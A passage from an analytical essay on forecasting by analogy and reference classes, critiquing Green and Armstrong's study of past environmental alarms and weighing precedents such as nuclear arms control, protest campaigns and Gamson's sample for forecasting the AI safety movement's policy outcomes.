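Green and Armstrong also scored answers only as right or wrong, so we can't tell from the experiment whether probabilities based on analogues are well calibrated, which a Brier score would measure. They tested individual experts rather than panels. Taking the most common answer in each conflict would have given the right outcome in at least three of the eight (the athletes, the dam and the nurses), where most structured forecasts were correct, but it would certainly have been wrong about the telecom takeover.

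### Later tests

Most later researchers tested a simpler version called semi-structured analogies, in which experts still list and rate analogues but then make the forecast themselves instead of using a combining rule. Green and Armstrong's experts were slightly less accurate than the rule, so these tests may slightly understate the full procedure's accuracy.

The early results were mixed. *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies* (Savio and Nikolopoulos, 2009) reported a small pilot with people of moderate expertise, which found no statistical evidence that analogies beat unaided judgement. *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies* (Savio, 2011), a doctoral thesis, found that analogies improved forecasts over a series of experiments, and that experts did considerably better than non-experts. But the number of analogues didn't seem to affect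 accuracy, which casts some doubt on the difference found earlier between using one analogue and using several.

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) compared forecasting methods on two real government programmes in an EU country. One subsidised laptops for university students, and the other trained parents in internet safety. Fifty-five experts forecast how many people would take part and, for the laptops, how quickly. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true figure.

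| Question | Unaided judgement (20 experts) | Semi-structured analogies (20) | Delphi (10) | Interaction group (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students who bought a laptop | 11.6 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Weeks until half had taken part | 214.3 | 145.7 | 111.4 | 71.4 |
| Parents trained | 46.9 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 5.4 |
| Parents certified | 56.2 | 44.1 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
| Parents who took up broadband | 146.0 | 190.7 | 166.7 | 100.3 |
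| Average | 95.0 | 87.0 | 69.4 | 43.3 |

In the Delphi method, experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. The interaction group met in a restaurant, where members shared their analogues and argued until they agreed on a forecast.

Semi-structured analogies cut the average error by 8.4%, but did worse than unaided judgement on two of the five questions. The whole improvement came from the question about weeks. Excluding that question, the average error was 72% with analogies and 65% with unaided judgement. The experts also recalled only about one analogue per programme or fewer, and Green and Armstrong found almost no benefit from analogies when experts recalled so few.

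The interaction group did much better, cutting the error by 54.4%. This conflicts with the finding that collaboration doesn't help. Pooling could well help when each expert knows of only one case, and the group recalled three or four analogues per programme. However, there was only one group, and all five members were in the high-expertise category, so the improvement may not be due to discussion.

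Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, found the same order of accuracy with a disguised space mission. Management students had to choose one of five ranges for the share of its scientific objectives the mission would achieve, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 22.6% of the time unaided and 27.3% with semi-structured analogies, while groups were right 57.1%.

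The first two figures differ very little. They correspond to 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the second is higher only because fewer people answered. The group figure is consistent with four correct answers out of seven. The same students used each method in turn over about a week, so the groups had already thought about the question twice. I give this study very little weight as evidence for analogies, and only slightly more as evidence for group discussion.

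The best later result comes from *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012), which forecast films' box-office revenue from that of similar films, weighted by similarity. According to Armstrong and Green, the test covered 19 unreleased films, raters took the analogues from a database, and the errors were less than half those of regression models. Film revenue suits the method unusually well because there are many past films with recorded revenue.

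Armstrong and Green put the average reduction in error across the conflicts, the government programmes and the films at about 40%, based on ten comparisons. This looks too high. In the eight conflicts, the share of wrong forecasts fell from 68% to 54%, a reduction of 21%, which is also the figure given in the 2004 paper. If the other two comparisons are 8% for the programmes and somewhat over 50% for the films, the average is probably below 30%. The review describes the conflict forecasts as "41% more accurate" than unaided ones, and treating that number as a reduction in error would produce an average close to 40%.

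The same review also covers simulated interaction, in which people act out the roles of the parties to a conflict. This method beat structured analogies on the same eight conflicts, but it isn't much of an alternative here because it is hard to see how anyone could act out ten years of a social movement.

### Reference class forecasting

A related method starts with a whole category of past cases instead of the closest few. Its best-known illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who led a team in Israel in the 1970s writing a school curriculum on decision-making. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls asking each member to write down how long the textbook would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

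Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. Yet a few minutes earlier, Fox's estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished after eight years, but the ministry never used the book.

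Kahneman calls the first set of estimates the inside view, because they came from the details of the project. Fox's second answer was an outside view, based on what had happened to others. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Reference class forecasting corrects for this by starting from the record of comparable cases and adjusting only for specific differences. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first practical use, in planning transport projects.

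Green and Armstrong cite the curriculum story in support of structured analogies, but structured analogies and reference class forecasting would use Fox's knowledge differently. If the most similar team Fox could remember had finished in seven years, the highest-rated-analogue rule would give a forecast of seven years and leave out the 40% risk of never finishing. A reference class keeps that risk in the forecast, but it gives every team equal weight, however little it resembled Kahneman's. Weighting the cases by similarity, as Lovallo and colleagues did with films, is a compromise between the two.

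The story itself is weak evidence for the outside view. Kahneman says that its accuracy in this case was "surely a fluke", and that the argument for it has to rest on general grounds. Some better evidence comes from a study of private-equity investments, in which Lovallo and colleagues found that a reference class worked better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier research on forecasters' written explanations, in which reasoning from a comparison class was among the strongest correlates of accuracy. This correlation doesn't show that such reasoning improves forecasts, since good forecasters may reason this way but be accurate for other reasons.

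Asking a language model to use analogies is a much weaker test of the procedure, because a one-line prompt leaves out most of the steps. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. Telling the models to reason by analogy improved their average Brier score by 0.002, and telling them to start from a base rate improved it by 0.011. For comparison, always answering 50% scores 0.25. Neither improvement was statistically significant, and those models are now far behind the best ones.

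The private-equity result supports using many cases, while Green and Armstrong's comparison of rules supports relying on the closest one. The two findings don't quite conflict, because Green and Armstrong pooled only the cases that experts happened to remember, not a systematically assembled class. A forecaster studying roads or films can assemble such a class from existing records. Social movements have no comparable records, so the forecaster has to compile the class by hand and decide which campaigns belong in it.

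## An earlier attempt to forecast a movement by analogy

Green and Armstrong (2010) compiled a class of this kind by hand to forecast the future of public concern about climate change. They called this concern the global warming alarm and already believed it was mistaken. Their paper, *Effects and outcomes of the global warming alarm*, concluded that the alarm would fade, "but not before much additional harm is done" by people acting on it. Nobody else seems to have used structured analogies to forecast a movement.

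Armstrong presented the results to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 31 March 2011. The written testimony, *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), also recommended that the government stop funding climate research and repeal its global warming regulations.

### The argument, step by step

The argument's premise is that concern about warming is the product of a political movement rather than of science. Green and Armstrong had checked one chapter of the 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, against a list of forecasting principles that Armstrong had helped to compile. Of the 89 principles they could rate, they judged that the chapter's methods broke 72 (81%), and they concluded that the forecasts were unscientific. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt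 (2007), in *Green and Armstrong’s scientific forecast*, mocked their position as "If our publications are not cited, climate sensitivity is zero". (Climate sensitivity is how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles.) His criticism is fair, because climate models calculate warming from physics, and a checklist of forecasting practice can't show that the calculations are wrong.

The next step was selection. Green and Armstrong searched the literature and asked experts for other cases of widespread alarm about serious harm that would be expensive to prevent. This produced 71 candidates. Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, gives three criteria for keeping one:

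1. The alarm came from forecasts of human catastrophe caused by the effects of human activity on the physical environment.
2. Experts, politicians and the media endorsed it.
3. It came with calls for strong action.

Twenty-six alarms were judged to meet the criteria, from Malthus's prediction of famine in 1798 to fears about mobile phone towers in 2008. Some fit the criteria poorly. The alarm about listeria in soft cheese, for instance, did not really forecast a human catastrophe. Three of the alarms are about population growth and famine, so there are fewer than 26 independent cases.

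Green and Armstrong then coded each alarm separately. They recorded how people had made the forecast, how accurate it was, whether the alarm called for substantive government intervention, whether governments intervened, what effect the policy had, and whether it persisted. By their coding, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. Twenty-five alarms called for government intervention, and governments intervened in 23. None of the interventions was effective, and 20 did harm.

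Finally, they projected this record onto global warming. They reasoned that if 26 similar alarms were false and acting on them usually did harm, the same would be true of this one.

This procedure was looser than the one they had tested on eight conflicts. It had no similarity ratings, so every alarm that passed the screen counted equally. The two people making the forecast also assigned the codes. The accuracy figures from the conflicts therefore provide little support for this procedure.

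### Radon and power lines

In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but thought the execution was badly flawed. He checked the two alarms he knew something about: cancer from electrical wiring, and lung cancer from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground.

Both had an accuracy code of −1, meaning the forecast was wrong about the direction of the effect. For wiring, this would imply that living near power lines prevents cancer. Gelman thought the consensus was that wiring has no effect, so the code should be 0. This correction does not change the conclusion, because the alarm was false either way.

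Radon matters more. Gelman understood that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. A commenter on the post, Phil (presumably Phil Price, who had worked on radon with Gelman), went through all five codes:

| Question | Green and Armstrong's code for radon | Phil's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting method | 2 (extrapolation from high doses) | 2 |
| Accuracy | −1 (wrong direction) | 1 (accurate) |
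| Did the alarm call for substantive intervention? | 1 (yes) | 1 |
| Did governments intervene? | 1 (yes) | 1 |
| Effect of the policy | 1 (harmful) | 3 (uncertain) |

Phil changed the second code because the best studies find more lung cancer at about the level where the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises homeowners to act. He admitted that 0 was debatable and that 4 (effective) might be a better code for the policy, because testing homes has surely saved lives but may not have been worth the cost.

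Gelman also doubted that advice to homeowners counted as "substantial" intervention. Phil pointed out that the study's word was "substantive", a weaker standard, and that the authorities test military housing and many schools. Another commenter added that the EPA's guidelines have made radon tests routine when houses are sold in high-radon areas. The intervention codes are therefore debatable, but the −1 for accuracy is very hard to defend.

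Gelman also objected that the risks weren't similar in scale. Radon and power lines could harm only a limited number of people, while the predicted effects of warming include flooding Bangladesh and destroying Miami. He still thought we might learn something from small risks about how people perceive large ones.

### The well-founded warnings

The three criteria don't require an alarm to be false, so a fair search should have found some warnings that were right. It did, including those about ozone depletion, leaded petrol, asbestos, acid rain and second-hand smoke, but Green and Armstrong coded these as wrong too. The list leaves out smoking itself. In *Forecasting global climate change*, Green and Armstrong (2014) accept that long-term smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease, but say that proper studies failed to support forecasts of serious harm to other people.

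A rival study reached almost the opposite result. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and found only four in which governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was unsettled. The two lists overlap:

| Alarm | Why Green and Armstrong rejected it | Hansen and Tickner's category |
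| --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | Poor knowledge of the relationships; the sea releases far more chlorine | Real risk |
| Asbestos | Harm to some workers, wrongly extended to everyone | Real risk (in schools) |
| Second-hand smoke | Studies failed to support serious harm | Real risk (lung cancer) |
| Acid rain | Little environmental damage, no harm to people | Real risk |
| Radon | Effect small or non-existent | Real risk |
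| Mercury in fish | Official "safe" levels too low | Real risk |
| DDT | No plausible way for it to cause cancer | Real risk |
| Electrical wiring | Thousands of studies found no link | Unsettled |

The clearest mistake is the study's ozone code, which implies that the 1987 Montreal Protocol did no good. Every country has ratified the treaty, which phased out CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rain washes most of the sea's chlorine out of the lower atmosphere, but CFCs are stable enough to reach the ozone layer and release their chlorine there. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. At its worst, the 2025 Antarctic hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons in 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). One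 mild year could be due to weather, but it fits the expected recovery.

Green and Armstrong also wrote that there was no scientific evidence that lead from car exhausts was harmful in practice. But American children's blood lead fell along with the lead in petrol in the late 1970s, and doctors know of no safe level. Both studies cite the same US government research programme on acid rain. Green and Armstrong report that it found little environmental damage. Hansen and Tickner cite its 1996 assessment, which found that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, though most forests were not known to be harmed.

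In several entries, the verdict depends on which version of the warning the coder chose to grade. For example, the asbestos alarm dates from 1939 and is about lung disease. The entry states that workers did develop lung cancer, but the coder graded the alarm as false because of later predictions about the general population.

The codes for harm have similar problems. The testimony uses the example of DDT, setting a 1972 ban against millions of deaths from malaria. But the American ban did not stop other countries from using DDT against mosquitoes, and the Stockholm Convention, the 2001 treaty on such chemicals, exempts malaria control. One of Gelman's readers, who taught forecasting, added that *Silent Spring*, the book that began the alarm, had a larger effect on public awareness of the environment, which a code for the DDT ban alone leaves out.

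Hansen and Tickner's results shouldn't simply replace the original codes. They counted an alarm as false only if there was high confidence that the activity did not pose the suspected risk, so uncertain cases could never count as false. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of their work for labelling many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Green and Armstrong put the burden of proof on the other side, counting a forecast as failed if there was no convincing evidence of harm. In each study, the choice of burden of proof made the reported result more likely.

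A moderate recoding would change only six of the 26 alarms to true: ozone, leaded petrol, asbestos, second-hand smoke, acid rain and radon. The rest would still be false alarms, and some of them clearly were, such as Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s and the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a short record by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases. With no true alarms in 26, the chance that the next is true is 1/28, or about 4%. With six, it is 7/28, or 25%, even before considering the evidence for warming itself.

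### How the authors defended the study

Green and Armstrong took steps to reduce bias. They asked for analogues from people with different views, especially people who believed warming was dangerous, and posted appeals on email lists and websites. Armstrong and colleagues called the findings preliminary and invited other researchers to recode the cases or do independent studies. They also told anyone who thought climate change was a special case that almost everyone believes this about their own situation, and that those who do should test that belief.

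PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), an article promoting the study, explains why readers might dispute the codes. It argues that the media cover alarms enthusiastically but not their collapse, so many people still believe alarms that researchers have debunked. This explanation is plausible for power lines but not for ozone or leaded petrol, where decades of later research supported the warning.

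The 2010 abstract also reported that the findings appeared "insensitive to which analogies are included". The study was bound to pass this leave-one-out test, because all 26 alarms have the same code for truth and removing any one leaves the answer unchanged. The test would have detected a forecast that depended on one unusual case, but not a mistake shared by all the codes.

### Two forecasts in one

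The study forecast both whether warming would be dangerous and how the public and governments would react. Past alarms are poor evidence about the danger, because the climate's response to carbon dioxide doesn't depend on whether Malthus was right about famine. They are much better evidence about the reaction, since similar institutions handle many different warnings.

The study's data suggest that the alarms led to lasting policy. Governments acted on 23 of the 25 alarms (92%) that called for intervention, and according to the 2010 abstract, costly policies stayed in place long after the predicted disasters failed to happen. The 2014 chapter is slightly more cautious, saying that alarms slowly faded from public attention while harmful policies remained "in many cases". Binding rules that outlast public worry are durable policy, so "fade" describes the decline in attention but not the policies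 that remained.

The 92% figure is too high to use as a base rate for movements in general, because the second criterion excluded alarms that politicians hadn't endorsed. "Substantive intervention" is also a weaker test than durable policy. Publicity campaigns about radon might count as intervention, but they aren't binding rules.

### The record from 2011 to 2026

The original forecast had no date and no probabilities, so it can't receive a Brier score. But the 2014 chapter made one checkable prediction, that global temperatures would stay within 0.5°C of the 2013 average for the next hundred years, and it named the University of Alabama in Huntsville's satellite record as the best measure. At the time, the record since 2008 seemed to support this prediction, because a forecast of steady warming had produced errors 27% larger than a forecast of no change. But 2024 was about three-quarters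 of a degree warmer than 2013 in that satellite record. In surface records, every year from 2015 to 2025 was warmer than any year before 2015. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that human influence had unequivocally warmed the planet.

The forecast about public concern also did badly. In July 2011, the PJ Media article *Warnings too vivid to be true* (Green 2011) said that roughly one person in two was concerned about man-made warming and that the alarm would fade. It predicted that people would lose patience as the costs of climate policy rose, much like the third stage of Downs's cycle, and said that polls already showed this happening. Concern was indeed falling at the time. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming fell from 66% in 2008 to 51% in 2011. It then recovered to 66% by 2017 and has mostly stayed above 60% since. Millions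 of people worldwide joined the climate strikes of September 2019. Street protest has been much smaller since the pandemic, so mobilisation may yet fade, but concern was clearly higher ten years after Green and Armstrong's forecast than when they made it.

Governments acted, as the 26 cases suggested they would. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015. In 2021, China opened a national carbon market and the EU passed a law requiring a 55% cut in emissions by 2030.

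The United States repeatedly reversed its climate policy. President Obama's main rule on power-station emissions never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019. The country left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 under President Biden and left again in January 2026. Congress passed large clean-energy subsidies in 2022 with only Democratic votes, and Republicans cut many of them in 2025. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for most federal climate rules.

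| Prediction | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature stays within 0.5°C of 2013 | About 0.75°C higher in 2024 | Wrong |
| Public alarm fades | Concern higher than in 2011 | Wrong so far |
| Governments adopt costly policies | Widespread action after 2015 | Right |
| Policies stay in place, as in the past cases | Mostly in the EU; repeated federal reversals in the US | Mixed |
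| Policies do more harm than good | Depends on the value of the warming they prevent | A record of laws can't settle it |

Under the outcome codes used here, climate concern became durable policy in the EU, which has softened some measures but kept its carbon market and binding target. At the US federal level, it counts as splitting. The study had a code for reversed policies, but it coded each alarm once for the whole world and did not record which party was in power. One of Gelman's commenters asked whether the codes referred to national, regional or local government, and for climate change the outcome code depends on the answer.

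## What makes a past case similar, and who chooses the cases

Green and Armstrong gave all 26 alarms equal weight, even those that had little in common with global warming. Similarity ratings should prevent that, but only if they are based on features that affected the outcome. A past campaign can resemble the AI safety movement in many ways that had nothing to do with how it turned out.

### Surface likeness and causal likeness

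The philosopher Mary Hesse held that an analogy supports a prediction only if the shared features have a causal connection to the outcome in the known case. She distinguished horizontal relations, which are resemblances between two cases, from vertical relations, which hold within one case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates the distinction with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The resemblance between the Earth and Mars in having moons is a horizontal relation, and any causal link between the Earth's moon and life on Earth would be a vertical one.

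That is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other ways. He didn't know how any of the twelve produced the attraction, but a strong correlation was enough. Nobody has a long record of correlations for social movements, so forecasters have to rely mostly on causes.

Counting similarities doesn't show how strong an analogy is, because irrelevant ones add nothing. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a more demanding test called systematicity, which favours analogies that match whole systems of connected relations. This test can also mislead. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the ancient planet is the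 better candidate because cold makes life harder.

Forecasters who rate similarity from 0 to 10 can make the same mistake. Suppose a past campaign won binding rules against a very strong industry lobby, and the AI campaign faces a weaker one. A forecaster would probably lower the similarity rating for this difference, even though a weaker lobby makes the AI campaign more likely to succeed.

The philosopher Paul Bartha's account is more useful here. It requires a clear connection in the past case between the shared features and the outcome, and no critical difference that would break that connection in the new case. Irreplaceable's walkout and the nuclear campaign of the 1980s both demanded a "freeze", but a shared slogan is weak evidence that the outcomes will be similar. Someone who cites the nuclear campaign as a precedent should say what connected it to later arms policy, perhaps a president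 who worried about public opinion, and check whether AI campaigners could rely on the same thing.

### How people choose precedents

In structured analogies, experts list past cases from memory, and people tend to remember cases that look similar on the surface. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which people had to argue a point about an invented situation. Each situation had the same underlying structure as the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when only the structure matched.

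Experts are better at recalling cases that match only in structure. This is a good reason to ask historians of social movements for analogues, even though general expertise didn't improve accuracy in Green and Armstrong's experiment.

Political leaders have similar trouble. In 1965, American officials compared Vietnam to Korea, to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and to Dien Bien Phu, the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) used interviews and declassified documents to argue that these comparisons shaped the decision to intervene and weren't just a way to justify it. According to *“Afghanistanization;” the Obama Administration's Use of the Vietnam Analogy* (Hornstein, 2021), Khong found that leaders choose analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities". Leaders also favour events they lived through.

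People can agree that a past case is relevant and still draw different lessons from it. As Hornstein explains, some Americans concluded from Vietnam that the United States should stay out of such wars, while others concluded that it should use overwhelming force from the start.

People also prefer precedents that ended well. David and Prémont, in *Bad Analogical Reasoning and Post-War Operations in Iraq After 2003*, examine why the Bush administration modelled the reconstruction of Iraq on that of Germany after 1945. The Balkans and Afghanistan were more recent cases, but officials didn't regard either as a success. On a flight to Baghdad in 2003, one adviser noticed that every colleague who was reading had a book about the occupation of Germany or Japan. Campaigners who cite the abolition of slavery may also be choosing a precedent because it ended well.

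The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May developed checks for this problem in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises them. Officials first list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone suggests an analogy, they list its similarities and differences. May advised more discussion if they couldn't find at least three of each. They should also ask what new evidence would change their minds. Neustadt and May called this Alexander's question, after a doctor who asked it about a plan to vaccinate Americans against swine flu. NASA's history office recommends similar lists.

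The comparison between AI and nuclear technology easily passes May's test. The entries below come from *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews work on the comparison. The last column is a judgement about what each entry means for the movement.

| Feature | Likeness or difference | Effect on the chance of lasting rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible harm on a global scale | Likeness | Raises public demand for rules |
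| Origin in a scientific breakthrough | Likeness | None that is obvious |
| Strategic value to governments | Likeness | Makes governments reluctant to limit themselves |
| States controlled early nuclear technology; companies lead in AI | Difference | Unclear: companies lobby, but states find it easier to regulate companies than themselves |
| Nuclear material is physical; AI is software | Difference | Makes rules harder to enforce |
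| Hiroshima showed the danger; people still disagree about AI's | Difference | Weakens the case for strict rules |

May considers three similarities and three differences enough, but they don't produce a forecast. One of them has no obvious effect, and another could work either way. The lists are still worth making because people have to state a comparison clearly enough for others to challenge it.

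### The reference class problem

Using a large class of cases instead of one precedent raises a different difficulty. As Hájek describes it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, we can classify the thing we want to give a probability in several ways, and the probability may change with the classification.

Suppose the AI safety movement fits two classes of movements, and 60% of past movements in the first class won lasting policy changes, compared with 20% in the second. Both figures are correct base rates, and neither class is automatically the right one. The forecaster could use only past movements that belong to both classes, but there may be just two or three. The narrowest class contains only the AI safety movement, which has no outcome yet.

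Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, find that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. Their result is useful to an insurer, but forecasting the AI safety movement is an individual case.

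AI belongs to at least four classes, and they point in different directions. The last two columns are rough impressions, not counts.

| AI as | Past cases | What usually happened | Prospect for binding safety rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A general-purpose technology | Printing, electricity, the internet | It spread, and governments regulated particular uses later | Good for some uses, but slow |
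| A catastrophic risk | Nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens | Governments restricted it but rarely gave it up | Moderate |
| A consumer product | Cars, medicines, toys | Safety standards, often after people had died | Good |
| A military asset | Submarines, military aircraft, drones | Few lasting limits, with exceptions such as the ban on biological weapons | Poor |

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks and to the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects, and also treats it as a continuation of the series of inventions from personal computers to mobile phones. Each comparison suggests different policies, such as safety audits for the risks and retraining for workers. Governments can adopt both, but a forecaster who wants a single probability must decide how much weight to give each comparison.

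### Do general-purpose technologies always spread?

In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman chose the first of these classes, general-purpose technologies, which lead to many other inventions and spread through the whole economy. He wrote that for them "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan shut out foreigners for centuries, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all three eventually gave in. Suleyman allowed that nuclear weapons might be a partial exception. He concluded that not building AI, or even slowing it down, isn't an option.

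One of Harrison's two main objections in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) is that technologies that spread in the long run can still be slow to arrive. The Ottoman delay in adopting the printing press lasted more than 250 years after Gutenberg, and even a short pause in AI development might be valuable.

His other objection is that these technologies are the wrong class for a question about restraint. A few giant companies are building the most capable AI systems, amid rivalry between the United States and China, whereas individual tinkerers developed printing, the telephone and the car engine. This objection is less convincing, because large companies soon spread the telephone and electric lighting, even if individuals invented them. Anyone trying to restrain those technologies would have had to deal with the companies.

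The objection about timing is much stronger, especially for a ten-year forecast. Suleyman's class also bears on a different question from the one about durable policy. Cars spread around the world but still have to meet safety standards. If the AI safety movement's main demand is mandatory standards and audits, it could succeed even if AI spreads everywhere.

### Harrison's framework

Harrison proposed choosing analogues by the forces driving a technology's development and people's motives for restraining it. The questions about development cover who is building the technology, its scientific, strategic and commercial value, how much lobbying power the companies have, and whether ordinary people would lose much by giving it up. The questions about restraint cover whether people saw the risks as present or future, whether they thought them catastrophic, whether there had been a warning shot,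 and how much the public benefited.

He then coloured each answer green if it was close to AI's, orange if it was a medium fit and red if it was a poor one. This is more informative than a single similarity rating, since a case can closely resemble AI in its commercial drivers but differ greatly in its warning shots. For instance, experiments in reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth raised fears of catastrophe, as AI does, but universities ran the main ones and are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies.

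For each case, he estimated how much protest changed the chance of the result. His definition of protest includes public advocacy as well as demonstrations.

| Result | Estimated influence of protest, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Specific British emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, Harvard's sunlight-reflection experiment | 30–60 |
| European moratorium on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
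| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British sunlight-reflection experiment | 10–30 |
| German phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
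| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

Each figure is the chance of the result with protests minus its chance without them. An estimate of 40 points for Europe's crop moratorium could mean that protests raised its chance from 50% to 90%, or from 5% to 45%. The figures therefore don't show how often such movements win, and averaging them wouldn't produce a base rate.

They are also very rough. Harrison spent two to four hours researching each case and asked readers with more expertise to correct him. He had also taken part in AI protests. His separate study of protests against genetically modified crops is more detailed.

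The choice of cases matters even more, because he looked for examples in which protest might have been influential. He set aside the Boeing 2707, for example, a supersonic airliner that lost its federal funding in 1971 after more than 30 groups lobbied against it, because he thought technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more. Leaving out cases because protest may have done little makes protest look more effective than it was.

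A forecast of what becomes of public concern doesn't depend on whether protesters caused the result. American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force ten years after the campaign against supersonic airliners peaked. The case would probably count as one where public concern was followed by durable policy.

The framework also omits the movements' tactics and membership, since campaigners can change those. That is reasonable for a study of protest, but a forecaster needs both because one of the three possible outcomes is that the movement splits.

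### What nuclear history is good for

Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. They cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. She argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons has three uses that don't depend on close similarity, in reply to the common objection that the two are too different for the comparison to be useful.

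The nuclear comparison supplies concepts, such as deterrence. One group of researchers adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. This is a warning that a plan for AI that locks in one country's advantage could fail for the same reason. The comparison also makes radical ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

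This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify forecasting from it. A past case can suggest a policy worth considering even if its causes were quite different. To predict the same outcome, a forecaster needs the causes to match.

Hatz's review also leaves out works that make no recommendations and works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. This probably means it includes fewer sceptics. All 43 works draw on the same nuclear history, and Hatz notes that two of the researchers she reviewed, Zaidi and Dafoe, raise this problem of having only one case.

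### Famous movements and ordinary ones

People usually think of the famous past movements first, and many of those are famous because they won. Suppose half of all movements succeed, and people remember eight in ten of the successes but only two in ten of the failures. Out of 100 movements, they would remember 40 successes and 10 failures, and conclude that movements succeed 80% of the time.

The sociologist William Gamson reduced this bias in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by randomly sampling from a long list of groups named in historical works. The sample contained 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. Each tried to mobilise people who weren't yet organised against an opponent outside their own ranks. Gamson recorded whether opponents came to accept the group as a legitimate representative of its members' interests, and whether its members gained new advantages.

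| | New advantages | No new advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 20 groups (38%) | 5 groups (9%) |
| Not accepted | 6 groups (11%) | 22 groups (42%) |

Of the groups, 26 (49%) won new advantages, a very different rate from what a list of famous movements would suggest. The rate of winning durable policy would probably be lower, because Gamson's measure could include gains such as higher wages and didn't require gains to last ten years. On the other hand, a movement can win after one of its groups has collapsed. The sample also misses groups too obscure for any historian to mention, and it ends before the campaigns over nuclear power or genetic engineering began.

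The reference class problem appears within this sample too. Sixteen of the groups wanted to remove or replace their opponents, and only one of them (6%) won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37 (68%). A campaign to shut down AI companies looks more like the 16, while a campaign for audits of those companies looks more like the 37. The AI safety movement includes people who want each, so its base rate depends heavily on which demand the forecaster treats as the main one.

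### Nominating and screening cases

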